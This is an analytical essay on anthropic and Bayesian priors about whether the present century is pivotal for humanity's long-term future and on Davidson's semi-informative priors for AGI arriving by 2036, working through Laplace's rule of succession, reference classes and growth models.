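The mathematics is right, but the whole increase in probability comes from worlds in which humanity ends with us. The probability that we are among the most influential people *and* that a trillion trillion others follow is as tiny as before. Mogensen has shown that this low prior is no reason to dismiss Parfit, who worried that the others might never follow, but he has not shown that we are likely to be the people who secure a vast future. Bostrom and Yudkowsky need more than Parfit does, because on their view whoever handles AI well this century settles what happens to the whole accessible universe.

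A defender of MacAskill could count past people instead of future ones. At least 100 billion people have lived so far, so the probability of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen did not think this helped. Nobody can send money to the past, so comparing ourselves with earlier people doesn't tell us whether to spend or save. MacAskill also believes that we have more influence than earlier generations did.

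### Importance as a sign of doom

Mogensen's average has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose someone accepts his 10% chance that we are the last generation and puts the other 90% on a trillion trillion people to come. If she then becomes convinced that she is in the top million, her probability of the long future should fall from 90% to about 1 in 14 trillion, because being in the top million is far more likely in a small population than in a vast one.

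Mogensen (2019) had already developed an argument of this type, with milder numbers, in *Doomsday rings twice*. He compared the hypothesis that 100 billion people will ever live, because humanity dies out during the time of perils, with the hypothesis that 100 trillion will, because it survives. About 10 billion people live during the time of perils, and only they can do much about the outcome. They make up 10% of everyone who ever lives if humanity dies out and 0.01% if it survives, so under the self-sampling assumption a person is 1,000 times less likely to find herself among them if humanity survives. Someone who began 95% confident of survival had odds of 19 to 1. Dividing those odds by 1,000 lowers her probability of survival to about 1.9%.

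This resembles the older doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed and which concerns our birth order instead of our importance. Being born as early as we were would be less of a coincidence if few people came after us, so the argument concludes that humanity is more likely to end soon than we would otherwise think. Many philosophers answer it with the self-indication assumption, which holds that we should start out more confident in worlds that contain more people. A world with a thousand times as many people gets a thousand times the weight, which exactly cancels the effect of being born early. The probability of doom then returns to what the evidence about actual dangers supports.

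Mogensen accepted that answer to the old argument but thought his own argument survived it. He said the cancellation works only once, when a person takes into account that she exists here and now, at a place in history that somebody occupies whether the future is short or long. He held that her importance then gives her new evidence, though her birth order does not.

This step looks mistaken on his own numbers. A person who knows that she occupies such a place is one of the 100 billion who exist on either hypothesis. All 10 billion important people are among them, so her chance of being important is 10% whether humanity dies out or survives. Learning that she is important therefore doesn't change the odds of survival. His argument still has force for someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption and rejects the self-indication assumption, but MacAskill accepts both.

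Mogensen did not conclude that the end is near. A person can instead conclude that she has less influence than she thought. We might live at a time of great danger and be able to do little about it, because the effects of one person's actions get lost in the complicated institutions they pass through. He leaned towards this answer without being sure of it. It is close to MacAskill's conclusion, but Mogensen reached it by doubting our influence over the danger, not the danger itself.

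### We already know that we are early

The repair to the doomsday argument also shows what is odd about MacAskill's prior, which treats us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. We know that we are not spread at random over the next billion years. If humanity has a vast future, we are among its first 110 billion or so members out of a trillion trillion, and we hold that astonishing position whether or not AI turns out to matter. Given that we are this early, we still need to ask how likely the most influential people are to live early too. If they all did, a random early person would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in the top million, which is small but far higher than the chance of being dealt three royal flushes.

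In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky used this point against the reaction that had kept him sceptical for years. He thinks we may be about to start filling an almost lifeless galaxy. A more cautious person might agree that this will happen but expect it to take 500 years, or even 100,000 years with civilisations collapsing along the way. On a timeline of the galaxy drawn to scale, the two views are less than a pixel apart, so the cautious person still believes that we live at the very start of the change.

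Someone could avoid this by holding that our descendants will never spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky listed reasons why they might not: settling other planets may be impossible, nobody may want to do it, we may destroy ourselves first, aliens may get in the way, or we may be living in a simulation. He put the combined probability of these reasons above 50%. But he thought calling them overwhelmingly likely would itself require "wild" confidence about the limits of technology or the choices of distant generations.

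His evidence that our position really is strange comes from astronomy. Space travel seems feasible, yet we see no sign that anyone else has done it. He thinks the best current explanation is that intelligent life almost never arises, so the hardest steps towards a galactic civilisation may already be behind us. He said he would change his mind if we found signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, because he would then suspect that whatever had stopped others from expanding would stop us too.

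The title's claim is true if it means that every view is startling, but a startling claim can still be probable. The essay gives a good answer to anyone who rejects a decisive century simply because our place in history can't be special. It does much less to show that this century is the special one. If the expansion might begin at any point in the next 100,000 years, ours is one of 1,000 centuries that could matter most.

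Karnofsky settled on a prior of roughly 1 in 1,000 that a given century is the decisive one. This follows if humanity will launch a stable galactic civilisation at some time in the next 100,000 years, or has a 10% chance of doing so in the next 10,000. He added that this prior was still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate of 15–30%, so the estimate needed a good deal of support from specific evidence.

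The same figure can be derived from MacAskill's paper. He conceded that living on a single planet, within easy reach of one another, was a reason for a major shift towards the hypothesis, and he thought the speed of economic growth was a stronger one. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which can't last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth is therefore confined to a brief stretch of history, and dangerous or decisive technologies are most likely to be invented while invention is fast. He wrote that someone who thinks it even 10% likely that the most influential time falls in such a stretch should give at least a 10% chance to our being among the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is 1 in 1,000 for each.

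So the prior rises from 1 in a million trillion to something like 1 in 1,000 without using any facts about AI. The two figures describe slightly different claims, one about people and one about centuries, but that explains only a few of the fifteen orders of magnitude between them. Someone who starts with such an extreme prior and accepts that one or two observations should move it by an enormous but unstated amount can't be confident in the result. MacAskill gave no figure for his posterior and said only that the hypothesis was quite unlikely.

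The philosopher Toby Ord proposed building earliness into the prior. MacAskill reports that Ord, commenting on a 2019 version of the argument, suggested a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when we know almost nothing about how often something happens. Here it gives early people a much higher probability of being the most influential than late ones. MacAskill objected that the result depends heavily on which people one counts, and that this prior would have led people to expect that the most influential humans were already dead. He also saw no reason to treat "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". Early people are hardly more likely than others to be funny, so he thought the reasons why they may be more influential should count as evidence and not be built into the prior.

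These are fair objections to Ord's formula. But it doesn't matter whether we put a fact in the prior or treat it as evidence, since the posterior is the same if each fact counts once and at full strength. MacAskill's scepticism looks so strong at first because his prior leaves out the facts about our position, and most readers remember the prior.

### Would the rule mislead people at a real turning point?

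Karnofsky also had a more general complaint. Presumably some people will live in the most important century, and he thinks we should be suspicious of any reasoning that would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't.

Taken strictly, this would rule out some good reasoning. Before a lottery draw, every ticket holder should believe that her ticket will lose. This rule misleads the eventual winner, but it is still the right rule, because it is correct for everyone else and she cannot yet tell herself apart from them. The important thing is that she can learn the truth afterwards. When the newspaper prints her number, she should believe that she has won, despite her prior of 1 in 100 million, just as we should believe the witness who reported a numbered ball.

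A prior is objectionable if no evidence could overcome it. Yudkowsky illustrated this in *Pascal's Muggle*. A poorly dressed stranger asks for five dollars and promises in return to use supernatural powers to save a googolplex of lives. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by a googol zeros, and a googol is a 1 followed by 100 zeros.) The "muggle" gives the stranger's claim a probability of less than one in a googolplex because the promised impact is so large. The stranger then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. By Bayes' rule the muggle must keep believing that the offer is bogus, whatever he sees next.

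MacAskill's prior is far larger than one in a googolplex. Sixty independent observations, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would raise a prior of 1 in a million trillion to about even odds. Starting from one in a googolplex, it would take far more such observations than there are atoms in the observable universe. MacAskill also says that we should sometimes move from extraordinarily low priors to substantial posteriors.

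Still, two features of MacAskill's argument move it toward the muggle's view. First, the prior shrinks as the possible future grows. He mentions that our descendants could reach eight billion other galaxies. If they settled those as well, the prior would fall by a further factor of eight billion. Discovering more galaxies within reach could then make it billions of times harder to believe that AI will be decisive this century, although nobody would have learned anything about AI.

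The other feature is the fishiness argument, which limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that careful people at an ordinary time would wrongly persuade themselves that they live at the hinge. Then their conviction has a Bayes factor of at most 1,000, and finding more people who are persuaded doesn't help much, because they may all share the same bias. With a prior of 1 in 100 million, the posterior can't rise above about 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky's complaint is justified here, because people who really did live at the hinge would have to stay unconvinced, however well they reasoned, for as long as reasoning was all they had. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the same evidence would bring them to about even odds, so Karnofsky's own starting point passes his test.

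*Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a commentary on MacAskill's paper, lists ways to defend the time of perils and value lock-in views. One, which it tentatively attributes to Ord, is to argue that if the self-sampling prior makes these views almost impossible, that counts against using the prior. MacAskill instead thinks that anyone who can't believe we are among the most influential people ever should reject the Bostrom–Yudkowsky account of AI.

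Neither direction of reasoning is fallacious. The choice depends on whether a person is more confident in the sampling rule or in her judgement that these views about technology are at least possible. The galaxy example favours trusting the judgement. A rule of thumb about random draws works well in the funny Scots example, where we can check it against the population, but nobody has checked it against a population whose members mostly don't exist yet.

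The same commentary suggests a weaker claim, that perhaps AI will fix the values of civilisation for a long time but not for ever. We would then be very influential without being the most influential people in billions of years, so the prior against this claim would be much less severe.

### This century or a later one

MacAskill's case is strongest where it compares us with people of the next few thousand years. Rapid growth and life on a single planet make our time unusual compared with most of a vast future, but both will probably also hold for the next few centuries. He expects us to remain mainly Earthbound for thousands or tens of thousands of years, partly because growth at the technological frontier seems to be slowing. Someone deciding whether to spend or invest only needs to compare the present with the times to which she could pass her money.

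He added an argument that needs no prior. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose spontaneously in piles of straw. He could not have known how long humanity might last or done anything about the risk of an asteroid, and most of us would now reject many of his moral views. We are better placed to influence the future than he was, and than people in 1920 or 1970, who knew nothing of nuclear winter and could do little about engineered diseases or misaligned AI. Influence has risen with knowledge, and since knowledge should keep growing, our successors will probably have more influence than we do.

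Mogensen raised three objections to MacAskill's argument. First, it implies that we are the most influential generation so far, which is the kind of special position that the self-sampling assumption makes improbable. Second, MacAskill has to explain how later people can have more influence than earlier ones when causes run only forwards in time. He can do so only by setting aside what earlier people achieved through those who came after them, and Mogensen could find no clear line between this indirect influence and direct spending. Third, the good a person can do by investing may have risen too. If it had always equalled the good done by spending, the upward trend would give no reason to wait.

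The last objection seems the most serious, because it concerns the decision MacAskill designed his definition for. But the comparison with 1600 still has some value as a warning, because we may be as wrong about what matters as that European was. If so, our best efforts to shape the far future could be useless or harmful.

Extinction risk is the best reason to think that influence can't keep rising forever. Mogensen took 15% per century as a plausible figure for the present. At that rate, humanity would more likely than not die out within 450 years, and would have a 99% chance of doing so within 3,000. For humanity to have even a 1% chance of lasting another billion years at a constant risk, that risk would have to be below about 1 in 2 million per century. Anyone who thinks that nuclear weapons and AI together pose a greater risk than that, and that a very long future is possible, must believe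 that the risk will fall sharply at some point. The people who live before it falls have an opportunity that nobody will have again. This supports Parfit's claim about the next few centuries more than it supports certainty that the crisis will come in this one.

Present-day altruists in particular may also have unusual influence. *Some initial thoughts* raises the possibility that few people today care much about the far future and that many more will later, and guesses that the researcher Carl Shulman had made a similar point. The first people to take up a neglected cause usually find the easiest opportunities. The commentary also doubts whether there has been any moral progress, as opposed to changing fashions that make recent societies look better to us. If there has been none, we have less reason to trust our successors with our money.

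For the choice between spending and saving, the commentary gives a much less extreme prior. Suppose that within the next 1,000 years there is one 20-year period in which people should spend their money rather than pass it on. The prior probability that we are in that period is 20 in 1,000, or 1 in 50. This is low enough to justify some scepticism, but ordinary evidence could overcome it.

| Claim and way of counting | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
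|---|---|---|
| We are in the top million, with a trillion trillion people to come | 1 in a million trillion | about 100 million billion |
| We are in the top million, with 100 trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
| We are in the top million, with a 10% chance that we are the last generation | 1 in 77,000 | about 8,600 |
| This is the century that launches a galactic civilisation | 1 in 1,000 | about 110 |
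| This is the 20-year period for spending, out of the next 1,000 years | 1 in 50 | about 5 |

These are priors for different claims, so a critic can't refute one of them by quoting another. Someone who says that AI will probably decide the fate of the galaxy this century can't use the 1 in 50, and someone who only thinks that this is a good time to work on AI safety doesn't have to answer the 1 in a million trillion. (A person who is unsure which count fits her claim can divide her confidence among several of them.)

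Raising the probability of Karnofsky's actual claim from 1 in 1,000 to his 15–30% requires evidence with a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430. MacAskill's warnings about vividness and wishful alarm are good reasons to check carefully whether the evidence is that strong. But ordinary evidence can provide a factor of a few hundred, especially evidence about when transformative AI is likely to arrive. If its arrival this century were very probable, the 1 in 1,000 figure would be out of date, because it assumes that each of the next thousand centuries is equally likely to be the decisive one.

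## From "ever" to "by 2036": priors about when

The prior of 1 in 1,000 for the decisive century spreads probability equally over a thousand centuries. Anyone who puts a date on AGI has to make a similar choice, because confidence that something will happen eventually leaves its timing open. The probability of AGI by 2036 is the product of two others:

P(AGI by 2036) = P(AGI ever) × P(AGI by 2036, given that it ever arrives)

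Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each give AGI a 90% chance of arriving within the next 1,000 years. Anna spreads her 90% evenly, so every year gets 0.09%. Ben thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until somebody builds it, and he needs a chance of 0.23% a year to reach 90%. Clara has little idea how hard the problem is, so she thinks in factors of ten. She gives 30% each to a wait of up to ten years, ten to a hundred years, and a hundred to a thousand years.

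| | Next 10 years | Next 100 years | Next 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (even spread) | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| Ben (same chance every year until it happens) | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| Clara (equal share for each factor of ten) | 30% | 60% | 90% |

Clara is more than thirty times as confident as Anna that AGI will arrive in the next decade. Arguing about whether machines can ever match people would not resolve this disagreement. Someone who thinks that AGI will come "one day, but not for centuries" therefore needs a separate argument for "not for centuries".

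Anna's even spread is less neutral than it looks, because her answer depends on where she stops. If she had chosen 10,000 years, her figure for the next decade would have been ten times lower. An even spread suits events with a known deadline, such as the next British general election. Clara's approach is weak because it starts counting from today, as if nobody had tried to build AGI before. People have been trying since the 1950s, and their failure should lower her confidence in an early success, though we still need to work out by how much.

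### The sunrise problem

Laplace considered a similar question. He imagined a person who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of n days, and asked how confident she should be that it will rise tomorrow. She can't use the share of past successes, because then three sunrises would make her certain. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance p of rising every day, and that she should treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally probable.

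A game with random numbers gives the answer. Draw p at random between 0 and 1. Then draw another such number for each day, and let the sun rise if the day's number is below p. The sun rises on all n days exactly when p is the highest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of this is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + 1 sunrises in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the probability of another sunrise after n of them:

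P(sunrise tomorrow) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It adds two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without, and then takes the share of days with a sunrise. After three sunrises in three days, it gives 4/5.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which people usually treat as the start of the field of AI. Every year she learns how much research and computing has gone into the field, and whether AGI exists yet. He asked what she should believe in 2021.

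By the end of 2020 she has heard of 64 failures. With failures in place of sunrises, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 65/66 that 2021 will be a failure too. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 will fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves about 20% for AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson thought this was too high because the rule would have given implausibly high chances in the past. In 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The predictions also depend on the unit of time. The ten-year chance falls to 83% if the isolated person counts in two-year periods and rises to 99% if she counts in months.

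Laplace's rule is flawed here because it includes only one reason to doubt that AGI will come next year, which is that it hasn't come yet. It leaves out a reason that was there from the beginning, that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year. People make the same mistake when they assume that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. A building that has stood for a month will probably stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings do.

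### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule but let the user choose four things. The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first attempt, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2. The number of *virtual successes* controls how quickly the user loses confidence as failures mount up. Laplace's rule has one, the imaginary day with a sunrise. The user also chooses a *start date* and what counts as a *trial*, which so far has been a calendar year.

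Write the first-trial probability as 1/d, so that d measures how difficult AGI looked at the outset. If she starts with v virtual successes, they must make up one in d of her imaginary observations, so there are vd of those altogether. After n real failures, the successes make up v out of vd + n observations:

P(success in the next trial) = v / (vd + n) = 1 / (d + n/v)

Setting d = 2 and v = 1 gives back Laplace's rule. Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability was 1/300, with one virtual success. The chance for 2021 is then 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364, where Laplace's rule gives 1/66. When there is one virtual success, the chances for a run of k trials also reduce to a simple formula:

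P(success within the next k trials) = k / (d + n + k − 1)

For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 this is 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 16/379, which is about 4%.

The first-trial probability is easier to judge as a waiting time. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/d, there is an even chance of success within the first d − 1 trials. Someone who chose 1/300 in 1956 therefore gave AGI an even chance of taking more than 299 years.

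Virtual successes are harder to picture, so Davidson suggested choosing their number by how much a run of failures should lower the estimate. Suppose someone starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees 100 years of failure. Her yearly chance falls to 1/1,100 with a tenth of a virtual success, 1/200 with one, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson thought 1/1,100 was an overreaction. It would suit someone who had been sure that AGI was either very easy or very hard, and who had now ruled out "very easy". A fall to only 1/110 would suit someone who already knew from many similar projects how hard AGI was. He preferred between a half and one virtual success.

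For the start date he mostly used 1956. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars first bought computing power comparable with a human brain's, raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. If the start date is 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always wanted to automate their work, the estimate depends on how the years are weighted. Counting every year equally gives 0.22%, but assumes that a year in the Bronze Age offered as good an opportunity to invent AGI as 1990 did. Weighting each year in proportion to technological progress makes the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only about 139 modern ones, and gives 3.1%.

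### Why 1 in 300?

Davidson estimated the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four kinds of achievement.

| Comparison | Davidson's reasoning | First-trial probability | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | A 25% chance of success within 100 years is a conservative estimate | about 1/300 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten were in progress, and he expected less than half of one to succeed in ten years | below 1/100 | Weakly |
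| Past inventions that transformed work and society | There have been perhaps two | below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year | about 1/170 | Least |

The comparison with ambitious technologies had the most influence. Davidson listed 11 successes in fields such as physics, medicine and transport, with a median completion time of 75 years. He then lowered his estimate because the list left out projects that never worked. An optimist who ignored those failures might choose 1/50, which implies a 50% chance of success within 50 years. Davidson thought it hard to justify anything below 1/3,000, because even that figure would give a serious and well-funded field only about a 3% chance of reaching one of its central aims in a century.

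He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a best guess of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He called all four arguments fairly weak, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, gives 4% as Tom Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability. This appears to be a mistake, since 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036 that results from his best guess. A first-trial probability of 4% would have meant a 50% chance of AGI by 1980.

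### Counting effort instead of years

Far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, so counting each calendar year as one trial is crude. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years of work on AI. If that total grows at a steady percentage rate, each year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, would get the same answers as from counting calendar years. But AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so each of its years counts as roughly two and a half ordinary ones. The 64 years of failure become about 160, and the 16 years to 2036 about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8%. The additional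 future attempts raise the figure much more than the additional past failures lower it.

Defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system gives an even higher figure. The language model GPT-3 held the record in 2020 and cost about $4.6 million to train. Davidson expected computation to become about 100 times cheaper by 2036, and he considered two possible costs for the largest system at that time, $100 million and $100 billion.

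To choose a first-trial probability for this version, he had to decide how many doublings of computation were worth one doubling of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. He reckoned the total stock of AI research had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 at the lower cost and 13% at the higher one.

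He averaged these results with three estimates based on biology. In the first, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time the largest system uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. The second replaces the brain's 30 years with all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution, which he put at about 10^17 times as much, and starts counting trials only when systems reach a minimum size. Like Clara's method, the third gives equal probability to every factor of ten between that minimum size and evolution's total. The average of all four estimates, with equal weight on the low and high costs, was 15% by 2036.

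Davidson admitted that the biological estimates depart from the spirit of his thought experiment, which leaves out estimates of how much computation AGI needs. Because the biological estimates bring object-level evidence into the prior, anyone who adopts the 15% can't count the growth of computing again later.

### Combining the estimates

Davidson gave a weight of 30% to each way of counting trials and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then updated these weights on the failed trials up to 2020. He illustrated the update with a button whose chance of making a popping sound depends on an unseen coin toss. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of a pop, and if it landed tails, a 1% chance. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. Suppose you press and hear nothing. Silence is more likely after tails, so the probability of heads falls from 50% to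 about 17% by Bayes' rule, and the chance of a pop on the next press is only about 14%.

Similarly, 64 years without AGI reduce the weight on the methods that made early success most likely, and raise the weight on AGI being impossible. With the calendar-year method alone, an initial 20% probability that AGI is impossible grows to 23%, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%.

Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, even though it assumed a 90% chance that AGI is possible. His most cautious inputs gave 1% and 5%, and his boldest gave 18% and 35%.

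### The same calculation from the end of 2026

Those figures describe what a person in isolation could reasonably have believed in 2021. Redoing the calendar-year version from the end of 2026 illustrates the method, but the result is not a forecast. If nobody builds AGI before then, there will have been 70 failures since 1956, and ten years will remain until the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/(300 + 70 + 9), or 2.6%.

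| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Nearly all of the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from having fewer years left. The chance for the next year hardly changes, from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance for a new 16-year period ending in 2042 is still about 4.2%.

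The versions based on research and computation would need new data on growth since 2020. But Davidson calculated in his 2021 report that his combined estimate of 8% would fall to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by 2025.

### Which inputs matter

Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed the report before publication, opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by remarking that less-than-ideal mathematical papers scatter their key assumptions throughout, so readers have to dig for them. Most of the assumptions in Davidson's calendar-year version make little difference to its 4.2% estimate. Halving the virtual successes lowers it to 3.6%, and reasonable changes of start date keep it between about 3% and 5%. But changing the first-trial probability from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the estimate sixfold.

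A common argument for scepticism is that people have been trying to build AGI for decades and have always failed. The failures are a good reason to reject very high estimates. If each calendar year since 1956 counts as a trial, they keep the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 20% or less, however easy AGI looked at first. But they can't justify a very low estimate. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, the chance for a 16-year period is 1.6% before any failures and 1.5% after 64 of them. So anyone who estimates about 1% needs a reason other than the record of failure to think that AGI would probably take something like a thousand years from 1956.

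Another objection is that the yearly chance can't have been constant, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested this with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so the yearly chance starts close to zero and rises over time. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%, as before, so lowering the chance in the early years raised it in later ones. The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% when the model required two achievements, and to 6.9% when it required a hundred.

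The estimate stays this high only because the model leaves open how many achievements remain. Suppose we knew that three remained, that people had been working on all of them since 1956, and that Laplace's rule gave each a 20% chance of being completed by 2036. The chance of completing all three by then would be 0.8%. It would still be 0.8% if people had already completed 997 of 1,000 achievements, although that record would suggest that the last three were within reach. The calculation treats the achievements as independent, which is the same mistake as in the example of the sweets that are all the same colour.

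A critic might also worry that a formula like this would make almost anything look likely, including the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replied that the inputs would be different. People tried for centuries to turn lead into gold, so the start date would be much earlier. No serious scientific field pursues it now, and the initial weight on "impossible" would be much higher.

The method handles small changes in the definition of AGI less well. Raising the required standard slightly would hardly change anyone's view of whether AGI is an "ambitious but feasible technology", so the first-trial probability would stay the same.

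### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

In the comments on the copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader called the method "useless". The reader objected to its most important input, arguing that the "first trial" isn't clear-cut, has no sensible probability, and has no connection with the success of later trials.

Davidson has a good answer to part of this. A trial is just a convenient unit, so nothing special needs to have happened in 1957. He chose the first-trial probability by asking how likely success was over a longer period, such as the first 100 years. If we count in months, the first-trial probability becomes about twelve times smaller and the estimate for 2036 stays the same. We could also drop the trials and assign probabilities directly to how long AGI might take. With his preferred calendar-year inputs, the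 chance in 1956 that AGI would take more than 600 years was one in three, and the chance that it would take more than 5,000 was 6%.

The complaint about later trials is stronger, because sixty-four failures only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364. The 4% estimate for 2036 therefore mostly reflects a judgement someone could have made in 1956 by comparing AGI with other technologies. Epoch AI also concluded that the results depend heavily on the choice of comparisons. That is a good reason to distrust the exact number, but the method isn't useless, because it shows a forecaster which judgement her forecast depends on and how much the forecast would change if she judged differently.

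### What the count of failures leaves out

Davidson deliberately left out how close AI systems are to AGI and how quickly they are improving. In the calendar-year version, a year in which AI made no progress counts the same as one in which it improved enormously. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of no AGI from 2021 to 2026 was 98%, so those six years barely change the estimate.

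For some questions, this kind of omission would make the method pointless. We don't need a prior for the next iPhone's release date once Apple has announced it. We can rule out a large colony on Mars in the next few years because we would see preparations long beforehand. Engineers could predict how many transistors would fit on a chip by extending a steady trend, because they could measure their progress. AGI has no agreed measure of progress, which is Davidson's main reason for starting with a cruder method.

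In 2021 he thought the missing evidence lowered the probability for the next few years, since the best systems were still far from matching people at running a company or doing scientific research. He suggested that people who agreed should count those years as failures in advance, which reduced the 8% to 4.6%. Progress since then may justify a higher probability, but counting failures gives no way to raise the estimate after an encouraging year.

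We can use Bayes' rule to update the prior on recent progress in AI. Suppose that this progress is ten times as probable if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. This evidence would raise the illustrative 2.6% to about 21%. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 the result would be about 9%, and with 1/100 about 37%. The factor of ten is invented, and to estimate the real one we would have to examine the AI systems themselves.

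## Comparing AI with past cases, and choosing which cases count

Davidson's prior for AGI depended mostly on which past technologies he compared it with. A reference class is the set of past cases used in such a comparison, and the base rate is how often the event happened in those cases. If 30 of a country's last 40 railway projects finished late, the base rate of lateness is 75%, which is a sensible prior that the next one will be late.

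Base rates often predict better than careful thought about the case at hand. In 2002 the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked one group of people for detailed plans of their Christmas shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group gave only a date, on average four days before Christmas. Both groups finished about three days before. Students who expected to complete assignments ten days before the deadline completed them one day before, as they said they had with earlier assignments.

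Comparing with past cases works for shopping because there are many of them and the next one will probably resemble them. Nobody has found a class of cases like that for AI. People compare AI with economic growth, earlier predictions about AI, failed prophecies, electricity and human evolution, and these comparisons lead them to very different priors.

### Growth since 1870

If AI does nearly all human work, the world economy might grow much faster than it ever has. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked how likely "explosive growth" is by 2100. He defined it as gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate.

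Economists who forecast growth to 2100 mostly compare the future with the modern economy. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, interrupted significantly only by the Great Depression, so this reference class contains fifteen decades without explosive growth. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Bell curves fitted to their answers gave a chance of explosive growth far below 1%.

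But the survey gave them growth figures for 1900 to 2000 and a warm-up question about recent American growth, and nothing about earlier centuries or advanced AI. Its designers had in effect chosen the reference class. Fifteen consecutive decades are also not independent cases, because they all come from one economy in which people had to do most of the work, and the dispute is about whether AI will change that condition.

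### Growth since 10,000 BCE

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used a much longer comparison, the history of gross world product (GWP) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The growth rate rose over that period, first passing 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

One explanation is that everyone can use an idea, such as the design of a plough, while only one farmer at a time can use the plough itself. Roodman imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so each input grows from 2 to 6 in the next generation, and output rises ninefold to 36. After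 one more generation, output reaches 1,764.

A curve that follows this pattern reaches infinity on a specific date. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to world population and jokingly predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman fitted a similar model to gross world product and added random shocks, such as plagues and wars. When he projected it forward from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman, who did not believe output could become infinite, took the result as a sign that the economy is unstable. When he added natural resources to a related model, the boom ended in a collapse.

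Davidson used Roodman's model to estimate the first year of explosive growth and got a median of 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky reported this as explosive growth by "2043-2065", which omits the part of the range before the median.

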